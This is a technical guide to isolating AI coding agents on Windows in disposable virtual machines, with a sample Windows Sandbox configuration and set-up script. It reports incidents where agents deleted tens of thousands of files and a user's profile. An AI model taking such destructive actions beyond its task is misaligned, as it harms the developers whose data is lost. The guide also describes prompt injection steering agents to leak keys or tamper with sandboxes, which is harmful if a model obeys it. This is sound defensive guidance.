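# Windows Sandbox and Hyper-V isolation as disposable environments for coding agents

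## Why run a coding agent in a disposable virtual machine

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to do software work. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. On Windows, an agent normally runs commands with all the rights of the person who started it, so a bad command can do anything that person can. One remedy is to run the agent, or only its commands, in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and delete the machine when the work is done. Options include Windows Sandbox, which is a feature of Windows, Windows containers with Hyper-V isolation, and Docker's small virtual machines.

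A developer opens PowerShell, the Windows command line, in a project folder, starts an agent and types, "The invoice test fails. Find out why and fix it." The agent program sends this request over the internet to a model in a data centre. The model has no direct access to the laptop, so it replies with text that includes a request to run a command, such as `npm test`. The program runs the command on the laptop and returns the output to the model. The model's next replies contain requests to read a file, change it and run the tests again. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the same division for OpenAI's agent, in which the model runs in the cloud and the commands run locally with a real user's permissions.

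Those permissions let the account delete every document in the developer's profile, read the keys to the company's servers, and publish code under the developer's name, although it cannot replace parts of Windows without an administrator's approval.

### Approving everything or allowing everything

The obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask before it runs a command. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows (a sandbox restricts what a program can reach), and its Windows users had two poor settings. They could approve nearly every command, even one that only read a file, or they could turn on Full Access and let Codex run everything without asking.

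Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls approving each command a terrible way to work because it is slow and users soon approve by reflex without understanding the question. Anthropic calls this reflexive approval "approval fatigue" and gives it as a reason for sandboxing Claude Code's commands. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review instead use an AI check to decide whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. Willison thinks these checks appear to work well, but they still depend on a model judging each action correctly, whereas a sandbox does not.

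A permission setting determines whether a command runs, while isolation limits what a running command can access. Isolation therefore matters more when an agent asks for approval less often.

### What can go wrong

A coding agent can delete files by mistake. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same incident, explains that the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. But the test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were only pointers to the working files. During a clean-up, Claude Code followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It also damaged the project's version history in Git, which could still list thousands of file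 names but no longer held the files' contents.

That account is based on the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer up. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar case from August 2026, in which an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. A virtual machine holding only a copy of the project would have limited either loss to that copy. A recent backup on another machine would have let the developers recover their files, and it is the simpler protection if deletion is the only concern.

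A developer's profile often holds SSH keys (files used to log in to servers) and cloud passwords, and environment variables, the named values that a program passes to the programs it starts, hold more secrets. Any command run under the developer's account can read these secrets and, if it has an open network connection, immediately send them elsewhere. Restoring a backup does not undo a leak, so the owner has to notice it and replace the leaked key everywhere.

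Malicious packages are one way such a theft can happen. `npm install`, the usual command for setting up a JavaScript project, downloads the packages the project lists and their dependencies, any of which can run code during installation. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert points out that a person who approves the command judges only the command itself, not the chain of steps it triggers. Developers ran this risk long before they had agents, but an agent that installs packages without asking runs it more often.

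A risk specific to language models is that an agent may follow instructions hidden in what it reads. The model receives the developer's request and the contents of files as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably tell what the developer wants from a sentence that a stranger planted in a README file or a web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *Beyond permission prompts*, which presents Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic warns that an agent misled this way might alter system files, leak SSH keys or download malware, and argues that a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Otherwise the agent could use an open network to send out any key it can read, or use unrestricted file access to tamper with the sandbox and regain network access. Willison adds that smaller, cheaper models are easier to mislead.

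### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. When a program tries to read a file, the kernel checks the account's rights before allowing it. Many sandboxes apply stricter rules at this check but leave the program on the same kernel.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a separate view of the disk and the network. In the mode Microsoft calls process isolation, however, the container still shares a kernel with the host, the user's real Windows system.

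The operating system inside a virtual machine, called the guest, starts up with its own kernel, which it shares with no other system. A hypervisor is software that runs beneath the operating systems and uses features of the processor to keep virtual machines apart. Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, runs directly on the hardware, according to Microsoft's *Hyper-V virtualization in Windows Server and Windows*. Hyper-V isolation puts each container in a small virtual machine.

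The difference matters once an attacker knows of a flaw in the kernel, and kernels are large enough that people keep finding flaws. If a malicious package exploits one from a container with process isolation, it attacks the host's kernel, and if it succeeds the attacker controls the whole laptop. In a virtual machine, the same attack hits the guest's kernel, so the attacker gains only a disposable operating system and needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in the services that connect guest and host, to get any further. Anthropic accordingly rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the ways of isolating Claude Code. The boundary is not perfect, and an attacker in the guest needs no second flaw to change files in a host folder that the user has shared with write access.

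### The agent inside, or only its commands

Anyone using a virtual machine must choose whether to run the whole agent inside it or keep the agent on the host and send only its commands to the guest. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) discusses the trade-offs, mostly for rented sandboxes in data centres, but much of the reasoning also applies to a laptop.

If the whole agent runs in the guest, the developer starts it as on any other computer, and everything it does happens behind the boundary. But the agent has to reach its model, so the key for the model's service must normally be in the guest too, where a malicious package or a planted instruction could expose it. Chase also reports an objection from Nuno Campos of Witan Labs that no part of the agent can then have more rights than the commands it runs. If the agent needs web access for searches, all the code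 the model writes gets it as well.

Keeping the agent on the host avoids both problems. The key and the conversation record stay outside the guest, so the record survives if the guest crashes or is deleted. Willison chose this arrangement for three prototype sandboxes, partly because an agent outside the sandbox cannot modify itself or its immediate surroundings from within, and partly because the boundary is easier to audit.

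The weakness of this second arrangement is that it confines only what the agent sends in. Claude Code's built-in sandbox divides the work in the same way, although it is not a virtual machine. It covers shell commands, but not the agent's own tools for reading and editing files or local MCP servers, which are helper programs that give an agent extra abilities. Willison's instructions for another agent, Pi, switch off the built-in tools so that reading and writing files also go through the sandbox. Chase considers delay the main drawback, since every command has to cross a network. The delay should be much smaller between a host and a guest on one laptop, though a program still has to carry each command in and the output back.

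### What it costs

Deleting the guest makes it safe to use, but deletion is also the first drawback. Closing Windows Sandbox removes whatever a malicious package left behind, along with the tools the agent installed, the settings it changed and any finished work that nobody copied out. If the agent itself was running in the guest, its login and conversation are deleted too.

The next session then begins with a bare system. The guest has to start and then be provisioned, which means installing and configuring the tools, credentials and project files it lacks. Provisioning may be trivial for a small script, but for a large project with its own compiler and a long list of packages, it can easily take longer than the start-up. A developer who opens a guest once a week to look at a suspicious repository will hardly mind the delay, but one who gives an agent ten short tasks a day will.

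Users of Windows 11 Home, the edition on many personal laptops, cannot use Hyper-V or Windows Sandbox. Microsoft includes Hyper-V in the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions.

Finally, working across the host and the guest is inconvenient. The editor, the debugger and the browser with its saved logins are on the host, while the agent's results are in the guest. To look at a changed file, the user has to either share a folder between the two, which weakens the isolation, or copy the file to the host. OpenAI decided against using Windows Sandbox for Codex largely because of this separation and the set-up it would require, and also because Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

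### What vendors now advise on native Windows

An agent runs on "native" Windows when it runs directly on Windows and not in WSL2, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux in a virtual machine alongside Windows. The distinction matters most for Claude Code. As of early December 2026, its built-in command sandbox works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, but commands on native Windows still run unsandboxed, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Anthropic advises Windows users to run Claude Code in WSL2, or else in a container or a virtual machine.

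If a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox on a platform that does not support it, the program by default runs commands without protection, which the user could easily miss. Anthropic explains that setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes it exit instead.

WSL2 also provides weaker isolation than the term "virtual machine" suggests. Even with the sandbox on, commands can read most of the machine, including credential files, and inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables unless the user explicitly forbids this. WSL also makes the Windows drives visible under `/mnt/c`. SoluTerminal's *Running Claude Code and Codex on Windows* (2026) warns that an agent there can read the user's Documents and Downloads unless the user turns off access to those drives. When a command in WSL2 launches a Windows program such as `powershell.exe`, WSL passes the launch to the host. Blocking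 this for sandboxed commands requires an optional filter, which the user may not have installed. With its usual settings, WSL2 is a convenient way to get Claude Code's sandbox but a poor substitute for a disposable virtual machine.

OpenAI, by contrast, has since built its own Windows sandbox, which Codex uses when it runs in PowerShell with the default permissions. OpenAI recommends the stronger "elevated" mode, which needs an administrator's approval at set-up. The "unelevated" mode is a fallback for when that approval is unavailable or elevated mode fails. OpenAI warns that giving Codex full access can lead to destructive actions and data loss. The sandbox restricts processes on the host, but they still share the host's kernel.

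GitHub Copilot's local sandboxing, which became generally available in October 2026, also covers native Windows (GitHub, 2026). It uses Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), an open-source kit that runs untrusted code under several kinds of isolation with one policy format. For Copilot, MXC translates the policy into the operating system's own controls. The feature is off by default in the Copilot app. If the system cannot enforce the policy, the sandboxed shell stops with an error (GitHub, 2026), which is a safer default than Claude Code's.

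Anthropic's advice is stricter for unattended work. It says that Claude Code should always run inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime when started with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which stops it from asking before it acts. The sandbox runtime isolates the whole agent, not just its commands, but it depends on features of macOS and Linux, so the options on native Windows are a container or a virtual machine. Among virtual machines, Anthropic points to Docker Sandboxes, which is free and does not require Docker Desktop.

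## How Windows Sandbox starts a clean copy of Windows

Microsoft announced Windows Sandbox in December 2018 for Windows 10 Pro and Enterprise, and its basic use has not changed since. The user opens it from the Start menu, and a clean Windows desktop appears in a window. Pulapaka (2018) writes in *Windows Sandbox* that the development team aimed to build a sandbox that behaves like an app but has the security of a virtual machine.

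An ordinary virtual machine is inconvenient for short jobs because the user has to install a second copy of Windows on a large virtual disk, set aside memory for it and wait for it to boot. According to Windows OS Hub, Windows Sandbox needs no separate Windows image to install, license or activate. It also avoids most of the other work by reusing the host's system files and memory and loading a saved snapshot of a booted system.

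### From click to desktop

Microsoft has published only an outline of how Windows Sandbox starts a clean copy of Windows. *Playing in the (Windows) Sandbox* (Ilgayev, 2021), from the security company Check Point, gives the most detailed account and analyzes a running sandbox with debugging tools. It covers Windows 10, and Microsoft may have changed some details since.

Ilgayev found three main components on the host. A service called CmService prepares the virtual disk and writes a description of the virtual machine that lists its memory, processors, disks and shared folders. It passes the description to a second service, `vmcompute.exe`, which manages all the containers on the computer. That service sets up a worker process, `vmwp.exe`, for the new virtual machine, and the guest starts.

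The sandbox desktop belongs to an account named WDAGUtilityAccount. WDAG stands for Windows Defender Application Guard, a Microsoft feature that opened untrusted websites in a virtual machine. Windows Sandbox uses much of the same technology, and Ilgayev found that the sandbox's base files came from a package with Application Guard's name.

### The dynamic base image

The guest needs a complete copy of Windows to boot from. Most Windows system files never change in use, so the guest can read the host's copies through links. A small number do change, and earlier use may have altered the host's versions, so Windows keeps clean copies of those files for the sandbox. Microsoft calls this combination of links and clean copies a dynamic base image.

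This arrangement takes up far less space than a second Windows installation. Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox architecture* lists the size of the package included in every supported copy of Windows as 30 MB compressed and about 500 MB after installation. The original figures in 2018 were 25 MB and about 100 MB.

Because the guest uses the host's system files, it also gets the host's Windows updates, whereas an ordinary virtual machine needs its own. But Microsoft states that software installed on the host isn't available in the sandbox, so a developer with Git, Node.js and a compiler on the host won't have them in the guest.

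### Layered disks

Ilgayev found more than eight virtual disk files in the sandbox's working folder. They use VHDX, Hyper-V's disk format, in which one disk can name another as its parent and store only the differences. In the sandbox he examined, the chain ran as follows, from the top down:

- a disk that Windows creates for each session, in a folder with a random name
- a disk that Windows creates once, when the user installs the feature
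- a disk that probably belongs to the saved boot
- a base template

Another disk, `BaseLayer.vhdx`, contains the folder structure of the whole system. Windows mounts it on the host and shares its contents with the guest.

When a program in the guest changes a file, the change goes to the session's own disk and the parent disks don't change. Windows can therefore throw away a session by deleting that disk, and the next session starts from the same parents. The clean-up may be incomplete, since Windows OS Hub warns that layer files can build up on the host and are hard to clear.

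### How the guest reads a host file

Ilgayev traced what happens when someone in the guest prints the contents of `kernel32.dll`, a core Windows library. The guest looks for the file on its virtual disk and finds an entry that has a reparse point instead of the file's contents. A reparse point is a Windows file system feature that redirects a request to another path.

A driver in the guest, `wcifs.sys`, detects the redirection and sends the request to a shared folder on the host. The request travels by virtual SMB, a version of the Windows network file-sharing protocol that runs over VMBus, Hyper-V's channel between guest and host, instead of a network. The worker process on the host receives the request and opens the matching entry in the base layer. That entry is also a link, so the host's copy of `wcifs.sys` redirects the request to the real file in `C:\Windows\System32`. The file's contents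 then go back to the guest.

The machine description that Ilgayev extracted marks this system share as read-only. A program in the guest can read the host's `kernel32.dll` through the share but cannot alter the file.

The guest accesses mapped folders, which are host folders the user chooses to make visible to it, in nearly the same way. If a developer maps a project folder, the guest has to send a request to the host for each file a build opens there. A large JavaScript project can contain tens of thousands of small files, so a build in a mapped folder may well run slower than one on the guest's own disk. Ilgayev did not measure the difference.

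### A saved boot

Even with its files in place, Windows takes a while to boot. In Microsoft's original design, Windows boots the sandbox once and saves its memory and the state of its processor and devices to disk. For later sessions, Windows loads that saved state instead of booting the sandbox again, much as a laptop resumes from hibernation. Pulapaka calls this "snapshot" and "clone".

Microsoft's current architecture page does not mention snapshots, but two later pieces of research support Pulapaka's account. The machine description from 2021 contains an instruction to restore the guest from a template. *Bootkitting Windows Sandbox* (secret.club, 2022), a guide to running custom code while the guest boots, explains that the sandbox's development mode turns snapshots off and makes start-up significantly slower.

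### Memory, processor and graphics

A traditional virtual machine receives a fixed block of the host's memory and keeps all of it, even when some is unused. Windows Sandbox shares memory with the host more like an ordinary program does. If the host runs short, it can take memory back from the sandbox.

The guest also saves memory through a technique that Microsoft calls "direct map". When a program in the guest loads a system library such as `ntdll.dll`, the guest uses the physical memory pages that already hold the library's unchanging code for the host. Each system still runs its own kernel with its own data, and Microsoft says that the sharing exposes none of the host's secrets.

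The saving is limited for a coding agent because it applies only to Windows's own files. A compiler, package manager and test browser each need their own memory in the guest, even if the same programs are already open on the host. The sandbox Ilgayev examined had a memory setting of 1,024 MB and four virtual processors. A blogger's more recent notes, also titled *Windows Sandbox*, give a default memory limit of 4 GB and a minimum of 2 GB. The user can raise the limit in a configuration file, and a big build may well require it.

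Processor time works in a similar way. Microsoft's hypervisor normally decides when each virtual machine runs, but Pulapaka describes an "integrated scheduler" that lets Windows on the host decide instead. The host treats the guest's virtual processors like the threads of an ordinary program, so urgent work on the host can interrupt less important work in the guest. A developer could keep typing in an editor while an agent compiles a project in the sandbox, though the build would take longer. Microsoft's architecture page still described this scheduler in 2024, but the current version doesn't mention it, so it is unclear whether the newest releases work the same way.

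Programs in the guest can also use the host's graphics processor, competing with the host's own programs for it. This requires a compatible graphics card and a driver that supports version 2.5 or later of WDDM, the Windows graphics driver model. On other systems, software called WARP draws the guest's graphics using the main processor. This could make an agent much slower at testing a web page or a game in a visible window, but it will hardly affect one that only edits files and runs command-line tests.

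### How long it takes to start

Microsoft says Windows Sandbox takes "a few seconds" to launch. The other published figures are longer, although they do not all measure the same thing.

Cua, which makes software for agents that operate a computer through its screen, says Windows Sandbox takes about 35 seconds to start. The figure comes from a comment in sample code and may include the time Cua's own software takes to become ready in the guest. It is probably a better guide for agent users than Microsoft's phrase, since an agent needs a guest that accepts commands, not just a visible desktop.

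The first launch can take much longer. Arm, which designs processors used in some Windows laptops, tells users in its installation guide to expect a few minutes. Windows may be preparing the base image and the saved boot at that point, which would explain the delay. On Windows 11 24H2 and later, the first launch may also trigger an update from the Microsoft Store, which Microsoft says typically takes 30 seconds to 2 minutes. If the update fails, the older version still opens and the update continues in the background.

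These figures cannot establish how fast the sandbox starts on a new laptop, because Microsoft and Ilgayev do not say what hardware they used and Cua's number is approximate. For anyone planning to launch a sandbox for each task, timing several launches on the actual machine and leaving out the first would give a better estimate.

The guest still needs provisioning after the desktop appears, which adds to the wait. Suppose Windows starts in 35 seconds, and installing Git and Node.js and fetching a web project with its packages takes another five minutes. Preparing ten sessions a day would then take almost an hour, but Windows start-up would account for less than six minutes of that, so a faster boot would save the developer little time.

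Ilgayev added the files of FLARE VM, a collection of malware-analysis tools, to the sandbox's base layer, and the customised sandbox started in 10 seconds. To do this, he stopped CmService, mounted `BaseLayer.vhdx`, copied in the files, unmounted the disk and started the service again. A developer could in principle add a compiler and a package manager in the same way, so that they would be available at the start of every session.

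Building a daily routine on this would be unwise, because the result dates from March 2021 and Microsoft does not support custom base images. According to secret.club, a change to the base layer takes effect only after the user deletes the saved snapshots and restarts CmService. A later Windows update could undo or break the modification. The change also persists after the sandbox closes, so a malicious file in the base layer would be present in every later session.

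### When the base image fails

Because Windows Sandbox relies on the host's Windows files, a bad update can break it. Windows Central's *Windows 11 Sandbox needs a community workaround to function* describes a fault that users encountered after the December 2025 and January 2026 updates to Windows 11. Its reporter encountered the same fault on a preview version of Windows.

In the forum thread *windows sandbox just spinning at start*, a user describes the logo stalling for about ten minutes before error 0x800705B4 appears. Meanwhile, a file named `sandbox.vhdx` grows to as much as 1 GB before Windows deletes it. According to another user's diagnosis, repeated in the thread, the folder for base images was empty, so the sandbox had nothing to start from. Windows's tool for checking system files found no damage.

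A person who opens the sandbox by hand would notice such a failure and could wait for a fix, but a program that opens it for an agent needs a time limit. When the limit passes, the program should stop with an error instead of falling back to the host.

### What the computer needs

Microsoft lists modest requirements:

| | Minimum | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| Free disk space | 1 GB | 1 GB on an SSD |
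| Processor cores | 2 | 4, with hyper-threading |

The numbers are the same as in the 2018 announcement. They are enough to open a desktop and try a small program, but a laptop with 4 GB of memory would run poorly with an editor on the host and a compiler in the guest.

Windows Sandbox requires a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor or, since Windows 11 22H2, an Arm one. The user has to turn on virtualization in the computer's firmware settings and then select Windows Sandbox under "Turn Windows features on or off", which may require a restart. Windows Home does not include Windows Sandbox. It runs only on Hyper-V, and Microsoft does not support it with hypervisors from other companies.

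Some developers work on a virtual Windows machine, such as a desktop in a data centre. Windows Sandbox can run there if the administrator of the underlying host enables nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine run inside another. According to Arm's guide, Windows Sandbox cannot run on virtual machines such as Microsoft's Azure instances with Arm processors.

### Fixed limits

The guest always runs the same build of Windows as the host because the two share system files. Microsoft's *Common questions about Windows Sandbox* explains that using the same build keeps the sandbox lightweight. An agent on a Windows 11 laptop therefore cannot use the sandbox to check whether a program also works on Windows 10.

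The sandbox also does not support the optional features that users add through the "Turn Windows features on or off" window. These include the Windows Subsystem for Linux and Hyper-V, so a project whose tests start Linux containers will not run there. The developer needs a full virtual machine or one of the container-based alternatives for such a project.

Since Windows 11 24H2, the guest has also lacked Calculator, Photos, Notepad and Terminal, although Microsoft says it will add them soon. The Store is missing too, but a user can still install a Store app from its package file. For an agent, these gaps are more a nuisance than an obstacle, because PowerShell works without Terminal and the agent can edit files without Notepad.

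Since Windows 11 22H2, data in the guest has survived a restart that the user starts from inside it. An agent can therefore install a tool that needs a reboot and carry on afterwards, provided that nobody closes the sandbox in between. In 2021, Ilgayev wrote that users could not install any program that required a reboot, and the machine description from that time configured Hyper-V to stop the guest when it reset. Guides still repeat this outdated limit.

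Microsoft's FAQ and overview both say that only one sandbox can run at a time. The FAQ also covers the version that updates through the Store on Windows 11 24H2, so the limit does not seem to be left over from older releases. Yet Microsoft seems to have designed the `wsb` command that came with this version to handle several sandboxes. Microsoft says that `wsb start` returns an ID for the new sandbox, `wsb list` shows a table of the user's running sessions, and commands such as `wsb stop` need an ID to select one. The blogger's notes mention the limit only for sandboxes opened from the graphical interface, so it is unclear whether the command line can start more.

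A developer should plan for one running sandbox at a time until Microsoft documents support for several. Three agents working on three tasks would have to take turns or share one sandbox, where one agent's packages and mistakes could disturb the others. An agent also couldn't start its own sandbox while the developer had one open to inspect a suspicious download.

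## A configuration file for one agent session

A sandbox opened from the Start menu has no Git, no agent and no project. A `.wsb` file, which is a short XML file, can supply all three. Double-clicking it starts a sandbox with the folders, network, memory and start-up command it specifies. The format had four settings when Pulapaka introduced it, and Microsoft's current reference, *Use and configure Windows Sandbox*, lists ten.

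This example runs all of OpenAI's Codex inside the guest, on a small JavaScript project called `invoices`. *Codex CLI on Windows* (2026) explains that Codex is available as a standalone program as well as through npm, JavaScript's package manager, which makes it suitable here. Another agent would need different files but the same layout.

The developer first creates two folders on the host. `C:\agent\invoices` contains a separate clone of the project's repository, with its own history. `C:\agent\tools` contains `codex.exe`, a set-up script called `setup.ps1`, and two archives, `node.zip` and `git.zip`. The archives contain portable editions of Node.js and Git (MinGit), which run without an installer.

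### The complete file

```xml
<Configuration>
  <MemoryInMB>8192</MemoryInMB>
  <ClipboardRedirection>Disable</ClipboardRedirection>
  <Networking>Enable</Networking>
  <MappedFolders>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\agent\invoices</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\work</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>false</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\agent\tools</HostFolder>
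      <SandboxFolder>C:\tools</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>true</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
  </MappedFolders>
  <LogonCommand>
    <Command>cmd.exe /c start powershell.exe -ExecutionPolicy Bypass -NoExit -File C:\tools\setup.ps1</Command>
  </LogonCommand>
  <vGPU>Disable</vGPU>
  <ProtectedClient>Enable</ProtectedClient>
  <AudioInput>Disable</AudioInput>
  <VideoInput>Disable</VideoInput>
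  <PrinterRedirection>Disable</PrinterRedirection>
</Configuration>
```

The memory line raises the guest's limit from 4 GB to 8 GB. A laptop with 8 GB in total should keep the default. Windows raises any value below 2,048 MB to that minimum.

The clipboard line blocks copying and pasting text and files between host and guest. By default, programs in the guest can read a password that the developer copies on the host. The developer can still turn sharing back on temporarily during a session. Windows OS Hub shows a menu in the sandbox's title bar that controls the clipboard, sound and video, and can also add a folder.

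Each mapped folder has three lines. `HostFolder` is the folder on the real disk, and the sandbox won't start if it doesn't exist. `SandboxFolder` sets where the folder appears in the guest, which is the desktop if the line is omitted. `ReadOnly` needs the most care because it defaults to false, so a developer who forgets the line gives the guest write access. The scripts folder is read-only and the project folder is writable, as in one of the examples in Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox sample configuration files*.

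The logon command runs after Windows has mapped the folders and the guest's desktop is ready. The format allows only one command, so Microsoft recommends putting anything longer in a script. Here, `cmd.exe /c start` opens PowerShell in a visible window, `-ExecutionPolicy Bypass` lets it run script files, and `-NoExit` keeps the window open afterwards so the developer can use it.

The remaining five lines turn off devices that a coding agent doesn't need and turn on one protection.

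### All ten settings and their defaults

| Setting | What it controls | Default | In this file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vGPU` | Use of the host's graphics processor | On, except on Arm | Off |
| `Networking` | Any network access | On | On |
| `MappedFolders` | Host folders visible in the guest | None | Two |
| `LogonCommand` | One command to run after logon | None | Calls `setup.ps1` |
| `AudioInput` | The host's microphone | On | Off |
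| `VideoInput` | The host's webcam | Off | Off |
| `ProtectedClient` | Extra isolation for the sandbox's session | Off | On |
| `PrinterRedirection` | The host's printers | Off | Off |
| `ClipboardRedirection` | Copy and paste between host and guest | On | Off |
| `MemoryInMB` | The guest's memory limit | 4 GB | 8 GB |

The file spells out even the values that match the defaults, so it will behave the same way if Microsoft changes one.

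Sharing the graphics processor gives code in the guest another part of the host to attack, a risk Microsoft warns about. The example turns sharing off because the agent works on the command line.

Turning on `ProtectedClient` makes Windows run the sandbox in an AppContainer, a restricted environment that limits a program's access to files, devices, credentials and other processes. The sandbox window displays the guest through Remote Desktop Protocol, Microsoft's system for viewing another computer's screen, and the setting should make it harder for an attacker to reach the host through that connection. Microsoft notes that it may restrict copying files in and out, which hardly matters here because the clipboard is already off. It does not let the user choose which addresses the guest can contact.

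No setting controls the size of the guest's disk. Windows OS Hub lists it as 80 GB, but a reader commenting on thomasmaurer's *Customize Windows Sandbox* (2021) reported a 40 GB disk that some large installers filled.

On a company computer, an administrator's policy takes priority over the file. The policies cover the clipboard, network, graphics, sound, video and printers, and since Windows 11 24H2 administrators can also forbid mapped folders or make them all read-only. Under a read-only policy, the agent could read the project but not save its work in the clone. Tenable's *101.2 (L1) Ensure 'Allow Networking' is set to 'Not allowed'*, an entry from a widely used security benchmark, recommends turning off the sandbox's network, which would prevent an agent inside the guest from working.

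### The set-up script

The script prepares the guest and leaves the developer in the project folder:

```powershell
$ErrorActionPreference = 'Stop'
if ($env:USERNAME -ne 'WDAGUtilityAccount') { exit 1 }

if (-not (Test-Path C:\apps\ready.txt)) {
    Set-NetFirewallProfile -Enabled True
    New-NetFirewallRule -DisplayName 'No local network' `
        -Direction Outbound -Action Block `
        -RemoteAddress 10.0.0.0/8,172.16.0.0/12,192.168.0.0/16
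    Get-NetAdapter |
        Set-DnsClientServerAddress -ServerAddresses 1.1.1.1

    New-Item -ItemType Directory -Force C:\apps\node, C:\apps\git
    tar -xf C:\tools\node.zip -C C:\apps\node --strip-components=1
    tar -xf C:\tools\git.zip -C C:\apps\git
    Set-Content C:\apps\ready.txt 'ok'
}

$env:Path = "C:\apps\node;C:\apps\git\cmd;C:\tools;$env:Path"
git config --global --add safe.directory C:/work
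Set-Location C:\work
```

The first line makes PowerShell stop when one of its own commands fails. The second checks the account name and ends the script if someone runs it by mistake on the host, where it would change the real firewall.

The long block runs once per session. It creates a marker file, `ready.txt`, at the end and skips the work if the file already exists. This guard comes from *Windows SandboxでのMSIインストーラーが遅すぎる場合の対処法、細かい問題修正など* (2025), a set of Japanese notes reporting that a restart inside the guest can trigger the logon script again, for instance when `ProtectedClient` is on.

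The firewall rule blocks the address ranges that home and office networks normally use. The guest normally sends its DNS requests, which look up the numeric addresses of names such as `openai.com`, to a private address on the host, so the rule would also block them. The next command therefore switches the guest to a public DNS server. On an office network that blocks outside DNS servers, the developer would have to use a permitted one.

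The two `tar` commands unpack Node.js and Git onto the guest's own disk. Each archive comes from the host as a single file instead of thousands of small ones. The script then adds the tools to the PATH, the list of folders where Windows looks for programs. Without this step, PowerShell would not recognise `npm`. Balcarek's *Run OpenClaw Locally on Windows Using Windows Sandbox for Secure Isolation* lists this among the common errors. The `safe.directory` line is needed because Git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another account, and the clone's files belong to the developer's account on the host.

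The developer can now type `codex`, sign in and describe the task. The clipboard is off, so the developer can't paste a key, but Codex can display a one-time code to enter in a browser on the host. Either sign-in method leaves a working credential in the guest, where any program can read it. Balcarek's *OpenClaw Sandbox Guide* suggests API keys that expire after, for example, seven days. A low spending limit on the key would further reduce the damage from a theft.

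Balcarek's own `.wsb` file has no mapped folders. Its logon command instead downloads the latest versions of Node.js and OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use files, the web and shell commands. The whole set-up fits in one file, but the versions may change from day to day. For example, OpenClaw 2026.4.24 crashed in Windows Sandbox because it could not handle a cancelled network check, and Balcarek had to go back to the previous day's version. A folder of saved archives keeps a working combination of versions until the developer chooses to update them.

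It's worth trying the file by hand before depending on it, because Windows may block some of the tools. In February 2026, __John_L_ (2026) reported in *Device Guard* that Windows had blocked downloaded programs inside the sandbox. Device Guard is Microsoft's name for rules about which programs may run. People who replied disagreed about the cause, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

### The network is either on or off

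Codex has to contact OpenAI's servers for every reply from the model, so it would start and then fail at the first request if `Networking` were set to `Disable`. Setting `Networking` to `Enable` gives every other program in the guest a connection too. The `.wsb` format has no list of permitted addresses, so the developer can't allow only OpenAI's servers and the npm registry.

The open connection makes leaks to the internet possible and may also let the guest reach the local network, since Windows connects the guest through a virtual switch and the host's network adapter. Microsoft warns that this can expose the internal network to untrusted programs. In a home, the guest could reach the router's settings page or a network drive. For offices, Balcarek points to databases, administration panels and development servers, which are often weakly protected because their owners assume that only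 colleagues can reach them.

The host's firewall doesn't reliably filter the guest's traffic. Mullvad, a VPN company, explains that Hyper-V's virtual network adapter passes this traffic along without the firewall's usual inspection. Microsoft has since added a separate Hyper-V firewall in Windows 11 22H2. Its rules apply to a `VMCreatorId`, which identifies the product that created the virtual machine. Microsoft's example is the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

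Windows Sandbox appears to expose no `VMCreatorId`. In *Windows Sandbox Leaks*, issuant (2025) asked Mullvad whether the sandbox could bypass the company's VPN. A Mullvad developer tested it with the VPN app blocking all traffic and found that DNS requests failed but other traffic still got out. After discussing it with colleagues, the developer concluded that filtering Windows Sandbox was most likely impossible without this identifier. The testing was limited and dates from early 2025, so Microsoft may have changed this.

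In the same tests, the sandbox's traffic went through the VPN while the VPN was connected. A developer connected to an employer's VPN on the host is therefore probably giving the sandbox a route to the employer's internal servers, and should disconnect before starting the agent.

The firewall rule in `setup.ps1` would stop an agent from connecting to the office test database by mistake, but it wouldn't stop malware, because the guest's account has administrator rights and can delete the rule. The Japanese notes raise the same objection to a similar rule and offer a script that runs programs under a second, ordinary account that cannot change the firewall.

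Codex's own sandbox could do something similar inside the guest. According to *Codex CLI on Windows*, the sandbox's elevated mode runs commands under a separate account, and firewall rules block that account's outgoing connections unless the user approves them. Codex could then reach its model, but the commands it runs would need the developer's approval to use the network, including for package downloads. The developer would first need to check that elevated mode works in Windows Sandbox.

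A filter outside the laptop is harder for malware to remove. Many home routers offer a guest Wi-Fi network that reaches the internet but not the other devices in the house. Connecting the laptop to it for the session protects those devices without any changes to Windows, though source code and keys could still leak to the internet. Docker's sandboxes provide finer control, since they block private addresses by default and let the user set further rules. With Windows Sandbox, a developer who wants the network fully off has to keep the agent on the host and send only its commands to the sandbox.

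### What remains after closing

Closing the window deletes the guest's disk, and Microsoft provides no way to save its state first. Windows shows a warning and asks for confirmation. With the file above, the result is as follows:

| Item | Location | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files and commits | Mapped clone | Kept |
| Project packages in `node_modules` | Mapped clone | Kept |
| Commits pushed to a server | Remote repository | Kept |
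| Node.js, Git and other installed tools | Guest's disk | Lost |
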